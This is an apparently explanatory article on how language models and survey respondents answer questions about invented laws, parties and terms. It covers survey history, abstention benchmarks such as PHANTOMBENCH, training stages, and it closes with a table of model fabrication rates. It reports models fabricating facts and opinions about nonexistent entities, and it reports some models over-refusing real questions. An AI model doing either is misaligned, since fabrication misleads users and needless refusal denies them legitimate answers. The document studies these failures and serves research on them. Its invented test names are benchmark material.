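# Abstention and fabricated opinions when language models face nonexistent entities

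## What a question about something that does not exist can test

A nonexistent entity is a named law, person, disease, product or event made up for a test. Pollsters have asked the public about such entities since the 1940s, when an American survey included a question about a "Metallic Metals Act", and many respondents have given opinions on them. Researchers now ask similar questions of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether a model will abstain, declining to answer as asked because it does not recognise the name, or will answer anyway.

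Take the Rural Ladder Safety Act, which no legislature has passed or debated. A user asks a chatbot what it thinks of the Act, and gets one of these replies:

- "It's a good law, and I'd like to see it properly enforced."
- "Congress passed it in 1994. It makes farms inspect their fixed ladders once a year."
- "I have not heard of it."
- "If it does what its name suggests, then it sets safety rules for ladders on farms, and rules like that seem worth having."

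The confident opinion contains no date or clause of the law, so there is little to check. It still presupposes, as the question did, that the Act exists, and it implies that the speaker knows enough about the Act to rate it. The invented description makes false claims that anyone can look up. "I have not heard of it" is a true statement about the speaker only, and it would stay true even if the Act turned out to exist. "There is no such law" is a much stronger claim because it covers every statute book.

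The conditional reply does not commit the speaker to the Act's existence or its contents. The speaker gives an opinion about ladder rules in general and states the guess behind it, so the listener can discount that guess. Without the "if" clause, the reply would be close to the confident opinion, which may well rest on the same guess without showing it to the listener.

Researchers who score models make roughly these distinctions. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a collection of more than 60,000 made-up terms and names, sorts replies into six types. A model can express uncertainty, suggest that the user has misspelt something else, ask for context, break the name into parts and guess, decline to give the requested detail while treating the thing as real, or answer as if the thing exists. Only the last counts as fabrication. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025), a test of how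 models handle unanswerable questions, likewise counts a reply as abstention if it points out a fault in the question. The conditional reply about ladders passes by either standard.

### Fabricated facts, pseudo-opinions and neutral refusals

A fabricated fact is a false statement about the thing, such as the year 1994 or the annual inspection. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys*, use "pseudo-opinion" to mean a substantive answer on a topic the respondent does not know. Nobody can look up whether "it's a good law" is correct. The fault lies in what the answer implies about the speaker, so Andersen and colleagues treat "I don't know" as the true value from which a pseudo-opinion deviates.

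People can also have opinions about real subjects without knowing the relevant facts. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of survey answers from people with no prior view, cites a Gallup poll in which 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget. In the same poll, 25% did not know whether the budget was balanced at the time, and another 8% wrongly thought it was.

A neutral refusal is easier to misread. Suppose the chatbot calls the Rural Ladder Safety Act contested and says it would rather not take sides. It adds that supporters point to deaths from falls and critics point to the cost for small farms. This sounds modest because the chatbot has withheld an opinion, but it has also made up a law, a controversy and two camps without admitting ignorance.

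Developers ask for neutrality for reasons unrelated to unfamiliar names, so a model could follow a neutrality rule perfectly and still treat every invented law as real. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that Claude should by default avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. They treat honesty separately, and they count deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document from the maker of ChatGPT, also separates the two. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Express uncertainty" as different rules.

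Smith's review classifies respondents by what they know (right, unsure or misinformed) and by whether they have an opinion. Nobody can be right about the contents of an invented law, so four of the six categories remain. A respondent who says "I have not heard of it" is unsure and has no opinion. A respondent who declines to take sides, as if the law were a real controversy, also has no opinion but is misinformed, like one who gives an opinion on the law. A tally that records only whether the respondent took a side counts the honest reply and the made-up controversy as the same answer.

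The usual classification of abstention in language models has no separate category for political neutrality. Wen and colleagues, in their survey *Know Your Limits* (2024), look for the causes of abstention in the query, the model's knowledge and human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built pairs of questions for each cause. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real title with a fictional one, so that "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" became a question about "Starlight Reverie". Their human-values pairs consist of harmful and harmless requests, such as how to pick a lock and how to plan a week's meals. Classifying a neutral refusal as missing knowledge assumes that the model recognized it didn't know the entity, which it may not have.

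A second question usually settles the matter. If the model declines to judge the Act but will supply the year it passed, ignorance was not the reason for declining. If it also declines to judge a famous real law, its refusal to judge the Act carries no information about whether it recognised the name. (Requests for fiction are a different case again. A user who asks for a debate speech in favour of an imaginary law knows that the model is not vouching for it. Askell and colleagues call this a performative assertion and exempt it from their honesty norms.)

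### Why an invented name makes a clean test, and where it falls short

To score an ordinary factual question, a researcher needs the right answer. Obscure subjects may have no reliable record to check against, and a chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs of mixed quality. Using an invented name makes scoring much easier. The Rural Ladder Safety Act does not exist, so any date a chatbot gives for it is made up. Similarly, if something does not exist, nobody can have formed an opinion of it before being asked.

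The hard part is making sure that the name refers to nothing. Jung and Gonen recombined pieces of real names to make new ones, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "pericline circuit". They then searched a collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and discarded every name that appeared in it. As they acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the remaining names refer to nothing. A thing can exist without appearing in the collection, and the collection stops in 2023.

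Names made of ordinary words also carry some meaning. If a model describes the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", another of their inventions, as a short film festival in Melbourne, it has done little more than repeat the name. Their scoring rule counts that reply as fabrication unless the model hedges, which seems harsh. A question about the festival's founding year avoids this problem because the name gives no clue to the answer.

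The larger weakness is that a program that replies "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), for example, includes a 100-question test where the right response to every item is to abstain, so the percentage correct is the percentage of refusals. A high score on such a test could reflect an ability to distinguish real entities from invented ones or a habit of refusing, and the score alone does not show which.

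Asking about real things as well makes it possible to measure selectivity, meaning how far a model abstains on invented names while still answering about real ones. Andersen and colleagues used a similar design with people, asking about six invented organisations and eight real ones. When Jung and Gonen added common real concepts to their test, the three models that had abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, all small) also tended to abstain more on the real ones, so some of their good performance probably came from general caution.

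That caution can also lead models to decline questions about real entities. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on such entities, found two small models whose descriptions matched the entity equally often, 38.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B gave false descriptions in 30% of cases and Gemma-2-9B in almost 59%. The test sorts every reply as matching, false or abstaining, so Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on under 3%. By this measure, the two models had about equal knowledge but differed in how readily they declined. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Mini, both from 2025, each declined about half of the questions, often enough that a user with a real question would soon notice.

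Models also sometimes abstain from questions they can answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) repeated questions on which models had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When asked why they had abstained, they almost always answered that the question was unanswerable. A question about an invented law has no right answer for the model to give once "Unknown" is removed, so a tester cannot tell whether the model abstained because the name was unfamiliar or merely because "Unknown" was an option.

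### How developers build a model

Whether a model abstains, and how selectively, depends on its training, which has several stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to answer users. A base model given the words "The Rural Ladder Safety Act of 1994 requires" will probably continue in the style of a legal summary, because sentences that begin this way tend to continue like that.

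In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to imitate suitable replies to example prompts, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. If some of the replies include "I'm not familiar with that law", the model can pick up the phrase, though learning *when* to use it is harder. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites some work in which fine-tuning taught models to abstain and other work in which it weakened that ability.

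Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chat model on scores rather than on examples to imitate. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the chat model so that its replies earn higher predicted scores. If the people comparing replies prefer a full, assured answer to an admission of ignorance, the chat model will tend to learn that preference. Some developers use a model for part of the judging. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", as TDWI (2026) describes it, the chat model first criticises and rewrites its own replies against a set of written principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten versions. A separate model then compares replies in place of people.

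The most recent addition is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The reward comes from the program rather than from human preferences. How this training affects a model's tendency to say "I don't know" depends a good deal on whether the program ever rewards that answer.

In practice, the stages of training are less separate than this order suggests. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that it trained a model on machine-written documents resembling pretraining text, and that the resulting change in behaviour lasted through later reinforcement learning. It is still useful to distinguish the stages, because any of them could contribute to a made-up law in a reply. The base model may have learned to continue the sentence, the example replies may never have included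 an admission of ignorance, or the reward may have favoured a full answer.

Judging whether a model abstains at the right times also requires the idea of calibration, which is agreement between the confidence a speaker states or implies and how often the speaker is right. A model that says it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers is well calibrated at that level if about 80 of them are correct. Any date a model gives for the Rural Ladder Safety Act is wrong, so the confidence that matters most is its confidence that the Act exists.

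### The limit of the comparison with people

A language model that answers like survey respondents is not necessarily bluffing as people do, because similar answers can have different causes. This problem already arises when studying people alone. Andersen and colleagues describe two rival accounts of why a respondent rates an organisation that does not exist. In one, the respondent performs a "mental coin-flip", picking an option more or less at random to get through the questionnaire. In the other, the respondent guesses from the name what the organisation does and gives a sincere opinion based on that guess. Both respondents can choose the same option, so Andersen and colleagues had to record how long each answer took to look for a difference between them.

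Researchers also suspect that respondents want to avoid looking ignorant to an interviewer, or assume that nobody would ask about something that does not exist. A model's replies come from its training, and there is no reason to assume that training produces anything like boredom with a questionnaire or embarrassment before an interviewer. Some connection is possible, since the training text includes many people answering questions and the rewards used in training may come from people's preferences, but it would need separate evidence.

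Models also have answering habits that can be mistaken for opinions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research on psychological and attitude tests of models, reports a finding that their answers to political surveys can become statistically random once researchers correct for the order of the options. A model that "supports" the Rural Ladder Safety Act in a multiple-choice survey may only be choosing the first option listed.

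## Why survey respondents give opinions on invented laws

In 1946 the psychologist Eugene Hartley reported on a questionnaire that asked American college students how close they felt to people of various nationalities, three of which did not exist. Most students did not object, and *No Opinion/Don't Know Response Options*, a set of slides from a course on questionnaire design, reports that 70% gave an opinion. Two of the invented names, Pireneans and Wallonians, resemble the Pyrenees and the Walloons of Belgium, so some students may have had a real people in mind.

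The Metallic Metals Act followed a year later. Sam Gill, research director at a marketing firm, asked people which of four statements came closest to their opinion of the Act. The choices were that it was a good move for the United States, that it was a good thing but should be left to the individual states, that it was all right for foreign countries but unnecessary at home, and that it was of no value at all. In March 1947 Gill reported in the magazine *Tide* that 70% had picked one of the four. All four statements imply that the Act exists, and respondents who had never heard of it had to say so without being offered that option.

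This figure, the best known in the field, is badly documented. Gill's article did not give the number of respondents, who they were, or how hard the interviewers pressed them for an answer. It did report that a third of respondents were in favour of incest, a word that many of them probably did not know. The survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser looked for records of the study and found none, and in 1981 they concluded that it should count as an anecdote. The number has also changed in retelling. *The Public and Foreign Policy*, an essay on American polling, gives it as 60%, with a majority of that group in favour of the Act.

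Most pollsters at the time thought such questions ridiculous, and few studied them seriously until around 1980. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati then asked people in the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. According to Smith, 33% took a side.

Schuman and Presser asked a national sample a similar question about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978 and the Monetary Control Act. Between 26% and 31% gave an opinion. Smith classes both as real but extremely obscure bills, so a few of those opinions may have been genuine. The rates are still close to the Cincinnati figure, which suggests that most respondents answer in much the same way whether or not a law they have never heard of exists.

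In 1986 Bishop, Alfred Tuchfarber and Robert Oldendick published a split-ballot experiment on invented issues. In this design, researchers randomly assign respondents different versions of a question, so any difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording or from chance. The three suspected that respondents felt pressure to answer, as the paper's subtitle, "The Pressure to Answer Survey Questions", indicates. According to the course slides, 34% of respondents offered an opinion.

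The slides list ten studies of obscure or invented subjects, in which an average of 42% of respondents gave an opinion. Hartley, Gill and a 1981 study in which 97% answered raise that average considerably. The other seven range from 14% to 34%, and the median of all ten is 28%. *Judgement in a social context* (Schwarz, 1993) gives 30% to 50% as the typical range, which looks too high given these results. A quarter to a third is a fairer summary of the older experiments, and a later British study found a lower rate.

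### What a filter question does to the rate

A filter question explicitly allows respondents to say they have no opinion. The mildest kind, a quasi-filter, adds a phrase such as "or don't you have an opinion on this?" to the opinion question. A full filter is a separate question asked first, such as "Do you have an opinion on this or not?" Stricter full filters ask whether the respondent has thought much about the issue, or has heard or read much about it.

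On ordinary questions, filters lead more people to say they have no opinion. Hippler and Schwarz (1989), in *No opinion filters*, count this among the most reliable findings in research on question wording. Across the eleven experiments in the course slides, a filter moved an average of 16% of respondents into the "no opinion" group, with a range from 9% to 24%. Smith reports that in the 1978 General Social Survey, a long-running American study, 4.7% of people asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative answered "don't know" when the question did not mention that option, compared with 22.4% when it did.

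The slides report Schuman and Presser's result as a correlation of .30 for obscure and invented issues, against .26 for real ones. If the .30 is the ordinary correlation between getting the filter and giving an opinion, half the sample got the filter, and 29% gave an opinion without it, then about 6% gave one with it. On these assumptions, the filter, a single added phrase, removes roughly four in five pseudo-opinions.

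This is strong evidence that the form of the question pressures people to give opinions. Most of those who gave opinions on the obscure bills would apparently admit that they had none if the interviewer raised the possibility first. Some still gave an opinion even when the interviewer offered that option.

The two correlations also imply that a filter suppresses opinions on real issues about as strongly as on invented ones. Some of the lost opinions on real issues are presumably no better founded than opinions on the Public Affairs Act, but others are worth having. The slides cite a study by Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg of people who chose "don't know" when they could and gave an opinion when they could not. Those opinions correctly predicted 76% of their votes in a referendum. Smith estimates that a third to a half of "don't know" answers come from people who are torn between two sides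 rather than having no view. The answer is also unstable, since according to the slides only about 20% of people who say "don't know" to a question one day will say it to the same question the next.

*The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting disagreement. Many experienced survey researchers expect a no-opinion option to relieve people who have nothing to report. The rival view is based on "satisficing", or doing just enough work to get through the questionnaire, and holds that a no-opinion option lets people avoid working out what they think. The course slides take the second view and recommend never offering "don't know", on the grounds that people with no information will say it anyway. That reasoning appears to conflict with the ten studies in the same slides. Nobody has information about an invented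 law, yet in the typical study more than a quarter of respondents gave an opinion on one.

The wording of the filter also matters. Experiments with 320 students at the University of Illinois and 104 at the University of Mannheim supported using the quasi-filter rather than the full filter. A strict filter might exclude people with real opinions, since many people have views on taxes without having "heard or read much" about a particular tax proposal.

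Pressing people for an opinion has the opposite effect to a filter. Cobb and Nance (2011) recorded this effect on a real issue in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*. They asked 663 adults in North Carolina whether they favoured more regional trade agreements. At first 51% chose "neutral", and opponents slightly outnumbered supporters among the rest. After Cobb and Nance pressed the neutral respondents to pick a side, a majority of the whole sample was in favour. Among people who said they often thought about trade, opponents led by about two to one. The pressed respondents leaned towards support strongly enough to reverse the overall result, whereas guessing would have split them about evenly and left the balance roughly unchanged.

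### Random answers

The idea that these respondents are guessing comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who introduced the term "nonattitude". He used data from a panel survey, which interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Individuals' answers to policy questions changed a great deal between interviews, yet the totals for the whole sample hardly moved. If people had genuinely changed their minds, those changes would have had to cancel out almost exactly.

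Converse's explanation was a "black-and-white" model with only two kinds of people: those who have a fixed opinion and always report it, and those who have none and pick a side at random each time. Suppose that 100 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 20 of them switch. Under the model, all 20 were guessing. A guesser has an even chance of giving the same answer twice, so there should be another 20 guessers among the 80 who did not switch, which leaves 60 people with real opinions. The model therefore predicts that in a third interview the 20 who switched should split evenly, whatever they answered the second time, while about 70 of the other 80 should repeat their answer.

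The model matched the data almost perfectly on one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, and fairly closely on the others. Critics answered that vague questions could produce the same instability in people whose underlying attitudes were steady, and in a 1979 reanalysis Robert Erikson rejected the model in its literal form. Smith makes a simpler objection, that Converse never settled how little belief there must be behind an answer for it to count as a nonattitude. The descriptions range from "no belief at all" to "very ad hoc feelings", and someone with an ad hoc feeling about a proposal is not answering at random.

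Invented laws provide a cleaner test than the panel did. Nobody can have had a fixed opinion on the Public Affairs Act, so under the model, every respondent belongs to the guessing group. Their answers should be unrelated to their party, their other attitudes or the preceding questions.

Smith concludes from the early experiments that many answers on invented issues follow from respondents' wider attitudes, and would probably be somewhat consistent if researchers asked again. This means that not everyone answers at random. Some respondents still could, because answers would still correlate with attitudes across the whole sample even if a good share of respondents were guessing. Smith thinks that some did choose without any regard to the subject.

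Some careless respondents approve of whatever they are asked about rather than answering at random. In a study of online polls, Pew Research Center (2020) classed respondents as "bogus" if they always approved regardless of the question, took the survey more than once, lived abroad or typed irrelevant answers. Only 1% of respondents met any of these criteria in panels that recruit members by post from random addresses, but the share was higher in polls that anyone can join. Habitual approval would inflate support for an invented law and for its repeal equally. At 1%, it could account for very little of a 30% response.

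### Where respondents get a meaning from

Smith distinguishes three ways a respondent might arrive at an answer. They may confuse the invented thing with a real one, guess what it is from clues in the question, or have no idea and choose blindly to avoid saying "don't know". The evidence in Smith's review suggests that strict cases of mistaken identity are rare and that many answers come from guessing at a meaning.

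For the Monetary Control Act, Smith lays out the guess as a syllogism:

- I support programmes to curb inflation.
- The Monetary Control Act is a programme to curb inflation.
- Therefore I support the Monetary Control Act.

The first premise is an attitude the respondent really holds. The second is a wrong guess based on the name, since the Act dealt with bank regulation. The conclusion follows logically, but a pollster can learn nothing from it about support for the Act, only something about how the respondent feels about inflation.

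On this view, two of the usual explanations, inference from the name and general dispositions, are parts of a single explanation. Respondents apply a general disposition to whatever they can gather about the law. If the name is informative, as "Monetary Control" seems to be, they can infer what the law is about. "Public Affairs Act" describes almost nothing. Respondents can gather only that Washington passed something in 1975 and that someone wants it repealed, so their answers have to depend almost entirely on their dispositions. A person who distrusts the federal government, for example, may be glad to see any of its laws repealed. Hartley's students could have answered in the same way, since anyone who is wary of foreigners in general can be wary of Pireneans without knowing who they are.

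If this account is right, changing the clues should change the answers. Fritz Strack, Norbert Schwarz and Michaela Wänke tested this in an experiment published in 1991. They asked German students for their attitude to an "educational contribution" without explaining the phrase. Just before this, some students had to estimate the average tuition fee at American universities, and others had to estimate how much the Swedish government pays each of its students in support. University was free in Germany, so a "contribution" could plausibly have meant money paid either by students or to them. Students who had been asked about Sweden were more favourable to it. When the researchers then asked what the educational contribution was, the students' definitions matched the question they had answered earlier. This is better evidence than any correlation with party or trust, because the experimenters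 controlled the clue.

In 1995, the *Washington Post* polled people about repealing the Public Affairs Act, an invented law supposedly passed twenty years earlier. It told some respondents that President Clinton wanted to repeal the Act and others that Republicans in Congress did. HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question in 2013 with President Obama in Clinton's place. Both times, Democrats and Republicans tended to favour repeal when told that their own side wanted it and to oppose it when told that the other side did. Naming a politician means the question is no longer only about an unknown law. A Democrat can reason that Obama probably has grounds for wanting the Act repealed, and voters judge most real legislation in the same way, since few of them have read it. The poll is therefore a fairly good measure of trust in Obama, but newspapers shouldn't report the result as public opinion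 on the Act.

### Interest, knowledge and self-image

The syllogism explains which side people take, but it is less helpful in explaining why some people take a side while most do not. Sturgis and Smith (2010) studied this question in *Fictitious issues revisited* by asking British survey respondents about policy issues that did not exist. (This is not the Smith who wrote *Nonattitudes*.) Up to 15% gave an evaluation, about half the usual American rate, although differences in wording and in the issues themselves make the two rates hard to compare.

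Earlier American work had found that pseudo-opinions were most common among people with less education, which is consistent with confused respondents guessing. Sturgis and Smith found that people who described themselves as interested in politics were also more likely to give pseudo-opinions. Political knowledge made pseudo-opinions less likely, though its effect was weaker. Because interested people generally know more, simply comparing interested and uninterested respondents would probably understate the effect of interest.

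Interest in politics also predicted pseudo-opinions more strongly when respondents rated their interest before being asked about the invented issue. Question order cannot change how interested people were when the survey began, so the difference probably arises because people who have just said they follow politics closely find it awkward to admit ignorance. Admitting ignorance might also lead people to rate their interest lower afterwards, but that would have strengthened the link when the invented issue came first, and the link was weaker in that order.

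Sturgis and Smith reject the idea that respondents choose their answers by a "mental coin flip". They conclude that respondents look for the likely meaning of the question, then answer based on their party loyalties and current political debate. Swatton (2025), in *Public Opinion and the Survey Response*, relies on their study for the often overlooked point that most respondents decline to answer questions about invented issues.

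De Geus and Green (2021), in *Attention! The meanings of attention to politics in surveys*, place more emphasis on self-image when interpreting the same study. They suggest that politically attentive people feel they are the sort of person who ought to have an opinion. They add that respondents who gave pseudo-opinions were more often men and scored higher on self-confidence. The two readings are compatible because self-image could explain why people answer at all, while party loyalty could explain which answer they give.

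Surveys show other signs that people adjust their answers to look better. Smith notes that respondents overstate how often they vote, over-report owning a library card, and admit to fewer drink-driving offences and bankruptcies than records show. They also say "don't know" far more readily to questions of fact than to questions of opinion. Smith suggests this is because only a factual answer can be marked wrong and expose their ignorance. In a 1956 study in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, between 14% and 47% of the people who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on the question.

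Psychologists study a close relative of the pseudo-opinion called overclaiming, in which people say they are familiar with things that do not exist. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues gave people lists of names and terms from subjects such as history and science, about one in five of them invented, and asked how familiar each one was. Someone who claims to know everything on the list will score well on the real items, so the researchers used responses to the invented ones to adjust the score, with signal-detection formulas that separate knowledge from willingness to claim it. De Geus and Green's summary of this research links overclaiming to self-confidence and narcissism. Some studies report that men overclaim more than women, others find no difference, and average levels vary between countries. In the Netherlands, Jan-Willem van Prooijen and André Krouwel asked respondents about a list of 25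 items (people, objects, ideas and places), none of them political and some of them invented. Those who overclaimed were more likely to have cast an anti-establishment vote in the Dutch referendum on the EU's treaty with Ukraine.

De Geus and Green brought the method into politics. Just after the European Parliament elections of May 2019, they asked 9,426 members of the British Election Study's internet panel which of twelve political parties they had heard of. Five of the parties were invented:

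| Party | Status | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The Brexit Party | real | 91% |
| Change UK | real | 78% |
| The Remain Party | invented | 37% |
| The Women's Equality Party | real | 19% |
| The Leave Means Leave Party | invented | 16% |
| Friends of the Environment | invented | 14% |
| The Pirate Party | real | 13% |
| The Pro-Business Alliance | invented | 10% |
| The Men's Equality Party | invented | 5% |

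(The three real parties left out of the table all scored 78% or more.) Almost twice as many people recognised the Remain Party as recognised the Women's Equality Party, which existed at the time and put up candidates. Britain had been arguing about Leave and Remain for three years, and several real parties had just stood on a promise to remain in the EU, so people could easily believe they had heard of a party called Remain. Friends of the Environment sounds like the charity Friends of the Earth.

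The same people answered about all five invented parties in the same format, so neither their vanity nor the pressure of the survey can explain why one name did seven times as well as another. The names' plausibility must be part of the explanation. This also makes it harder to separate why people answer from what they answer, because people are evidently readier to claim a name that is easy to place.

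Self-image still seems to matter. People who reported paying more attention to politics were more likely to say they recognised both the invented parties and the new real ones. De Geus and Green then divided respondents by what they actually knew. Among those with high political knowledge, attention made little difference to accuracy or improved it. The errors came from people who said they followed politics closely but knew little about it. De Geus and Green attributed this to a mixture of satisficing and living up to a social norm. Respondents answered on a computer with no interviewer present, so if they were trying to impress anyone, it may have been themselves.

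Questions about people's own behaviour give much lower rates. In the same study of online polls, Pew Research Center asked people which of five websites they used at least once a month. Three were YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and the other two, FizzyPress and Doromojo, were invented. Only 1% to 2% of people in opt-in panels chose an invented site, as did 2% of a sample of online gig workers. The rates may be lower than for invented laws because people know which websites they visit and don't have to infer it, because "Doromojo" gives no clue to what the site might be, or because skipping an item on a list is easier than telling an interviewer "I don't know". The ease of skipping is probably not the main reason, because when De Geus and Green used a tick-all-that-apply list in a pilot with 420 people, 31% still ticked the Remain Party.

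### The case for the respondents

Schwarz argues that the researchers are the ones who misbehaved, although the answers can make respondents look foolish or vain. The argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers expect one another to be clear, relevant, truthful and as informative as the occasion requires. A listener who hears an odd remark therefore assumes that it has a point and looks for one. Asking someone's opinion of the Public Affairs Act presupposes that the Act exists. This would be a safe assumption in ordinary life, where people do not ask strangers about laws they have made up.

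Survey interviews make things worse because respondents can't get the clarification they would get in conversation. If they ask "Which act is that?", a trained interviewer, aiming to treat everyone identically, repeats the question or replies "Whatever it means to you". Respondents then have to work out the meaning from the name and the surrounding questions, as the German students did with the educational contribution. Schwarz regards the students' answers as sensible replies to a question the researcher should not have asked.

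More generally, the theory predicts that people will stop straining to find a point once they have reason to doubt that there is one. Schwarz reports several experiments in which this happened. In one, students read a description of a man and estimated the chance that he was an engineer, knowing that 30% of the group he came from were engineers. Their average estimate was 76% when they believed that a psychologist had written the description, but 40% when they believed that a computer had assembled the same sentences at random. In another, by David Dodd and Jeffrey Bradshaw, misleading questions about a car accident distorted witnesses' memories when the researcher asked them, but not when the witnesses thought the questions came from the defendant's lawyer.

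The course slides similarly fault the researcher for implying that the issue was real and well known. They also cite the pollster Warren Mitofsky, who defends the opinions themselves. He argues that someone who knows nothing about Chad can still have a view on foreign aid, and would act on it if a decision about aid to Chad came up. He adds that many members of Congress who vote on aid to Chad may be in the same position.

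That defence works better for Chad than for the Monetary Control Act. Aid to Chad is foreign aid, so a general opinion about foreign aid applies to it. People who took the Monetary Control Act for an anti-inflation measure applied a sound opinion to the wrong kind of law, and would presumably have changed their answer on learning what was in it. Smith's distinction is about right. When someone opposes a minimum wage increase knowing only that "increase" suggests more government, Smith thinks it may be fairer to say that person has an attitude to government but none to the minimum wage.

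The conversational argument also justifies only believing that the Act exists, not giving an opinion on it. A respondent who believes the pollster can still reply "I haven't heard of that one", which is cooperative, relevant and true. Most respondents to the better-documented surveys declined to take a side. They heard the same question, with the same presupposition, as the minority who gave an opinion, so the presupposition cannot explain why the two groups answered differently.

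The caveat is missing partly because of the question format. Someone might well think "if it's what it sounds like, I'm for it", but a closed question has no option for the condition, so the interviewer records only "favour". Nobody can tell from the published percentages how many pseudo-opinions began this way. A survey could separate them from bluffs by letting people answer in their own words, or by asking them afterwards what they took the law to be.

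It is harder for this defence to explain who gives pseudo-opinions. If they were just competent guesses at a speaker's meaning, knowledgeable people should be at least as likely to give them, but Sturgis and Smith found that they were less likely. Perhaps people who know politics well can tell that an unfamiliar law is suspicious, and so stop assuming that the question is in good faith. That could explain the effect of knowledge, but not why claiming an interest in politics a few minutes earlier should make people more likely to give a pseudo-opinion.

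Answering "yes" to a recognition question is also hard to explain as politeness towards the pollster. "Have you heard of the Remain Party?" is about the respondent's own memory, so "no" is a fully cooperative answer. Some of the 37% who answered "yes" may have had a sincere false memory, formed from three years of headlines containing "Remain".

Experiments published in 2015 by Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning came closest to ruling out the explanation that respondents trust the questioner to ask about real things. People who rated their own financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim familiarity with invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. In one experiment, the researchers warned participants in advance that some of the items did not exist, yet the link between self-rated knowledge and false claims was no weaker. The warning may still have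 made everyone somewhat more careful, so this result does not rule out a role for trust in the questioner. When another experiment made people feel more expert about geography, they claimed to know more places that do not exist.

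## How often models fabricate when asked about invented entities

In the better-documented American surveys, between a quarter and a third of respondents took a side on an obscure or invented law. No similar figure exists for language models, because the results vary so much with the model and the question. In *PHANTOMBENCH* (June 2026), Jung and Gonen asked several models about roughly a thousand invented terms. Llama 3.1 8B gave a date of origin for about 1% of them, while Gemma 3 12B explained the meaning of 87%.

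### Making the names and asking about them

Jung and Gonen invent technical terms and named entities in different ways. For a technical term, they take a real one of up to four words and replace half of the words with words from other terms, or with new words spliced from two real ones. For example, they combine "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", which turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Entity names tend to combine a common pattern with a rarer, more specific part, so Jung and Gonen count how often each phrase occurs in a list of real names and join rare phrases to common ones. For example, they join "Battle for", which is common among historical events, to "Wagner", which is rare, to get "Battle for Wagner".

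They then search for each name in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, using four styles of capitalisation, and remove any name that appears. This leaves 36,901 terms, most of them medical, and 25,510 entities such as festivals, elections and accidents. For most models, a name's absence from Dolma only suggests that it is new to them, because they were trained on other text. The exception is OLMo 7B, which was trained on Dolma.

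The training text matters because some researchers define hallucination by it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's input or training data, whether or not it is true. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. A model that describes the stock of Storyhouse, an invented bookshop in Hong Kong, is hallucinating. For invented names, this definition gives the same result as one based on factual accuracy, since neither the training data nor the world supports the answer.

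Bang and colleagues also generate new questions each time they run their tests, because a published list can end up in the training data of later models. The Metallic Metals Act would be a poor test item today because plenty of writing about surveys explains that it never existed.

Two people rated a sample of the *PHANTOMBENCH* names alongside rare real ones. They found no clear difference in plausibility, but they rated the invented entities less specific, with an average of 2.6 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for the real ones. Many of the invented entities may therefore have the same weakness as the Melbourne film festival, whose name partly describes what it is.

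Each model gets four kinds of question. One asks openly whether the thing exists, and the others ask what it means, when it began or happened, and where. The last three take its existence for granted. Because the replies are free text, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides whether each one abstains. On a sample of 120 replies, its verdicts matched those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators matched one another. (It is also one of the models under test, so it marked its own replies.)

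### Rates by model and by question

This table gives the fabrication rates that Jung and Gonen found on a subset of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | Terms: exists? | Meaning | Date | Place | Entities: exists? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 26 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 11 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
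| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 | 28 | 5 | 13 | 7 | 20 | 16 | 24 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 55 | 32 | 44 | 17 | 48 | 20 | 35 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33 | 87 | 69 | 85 | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
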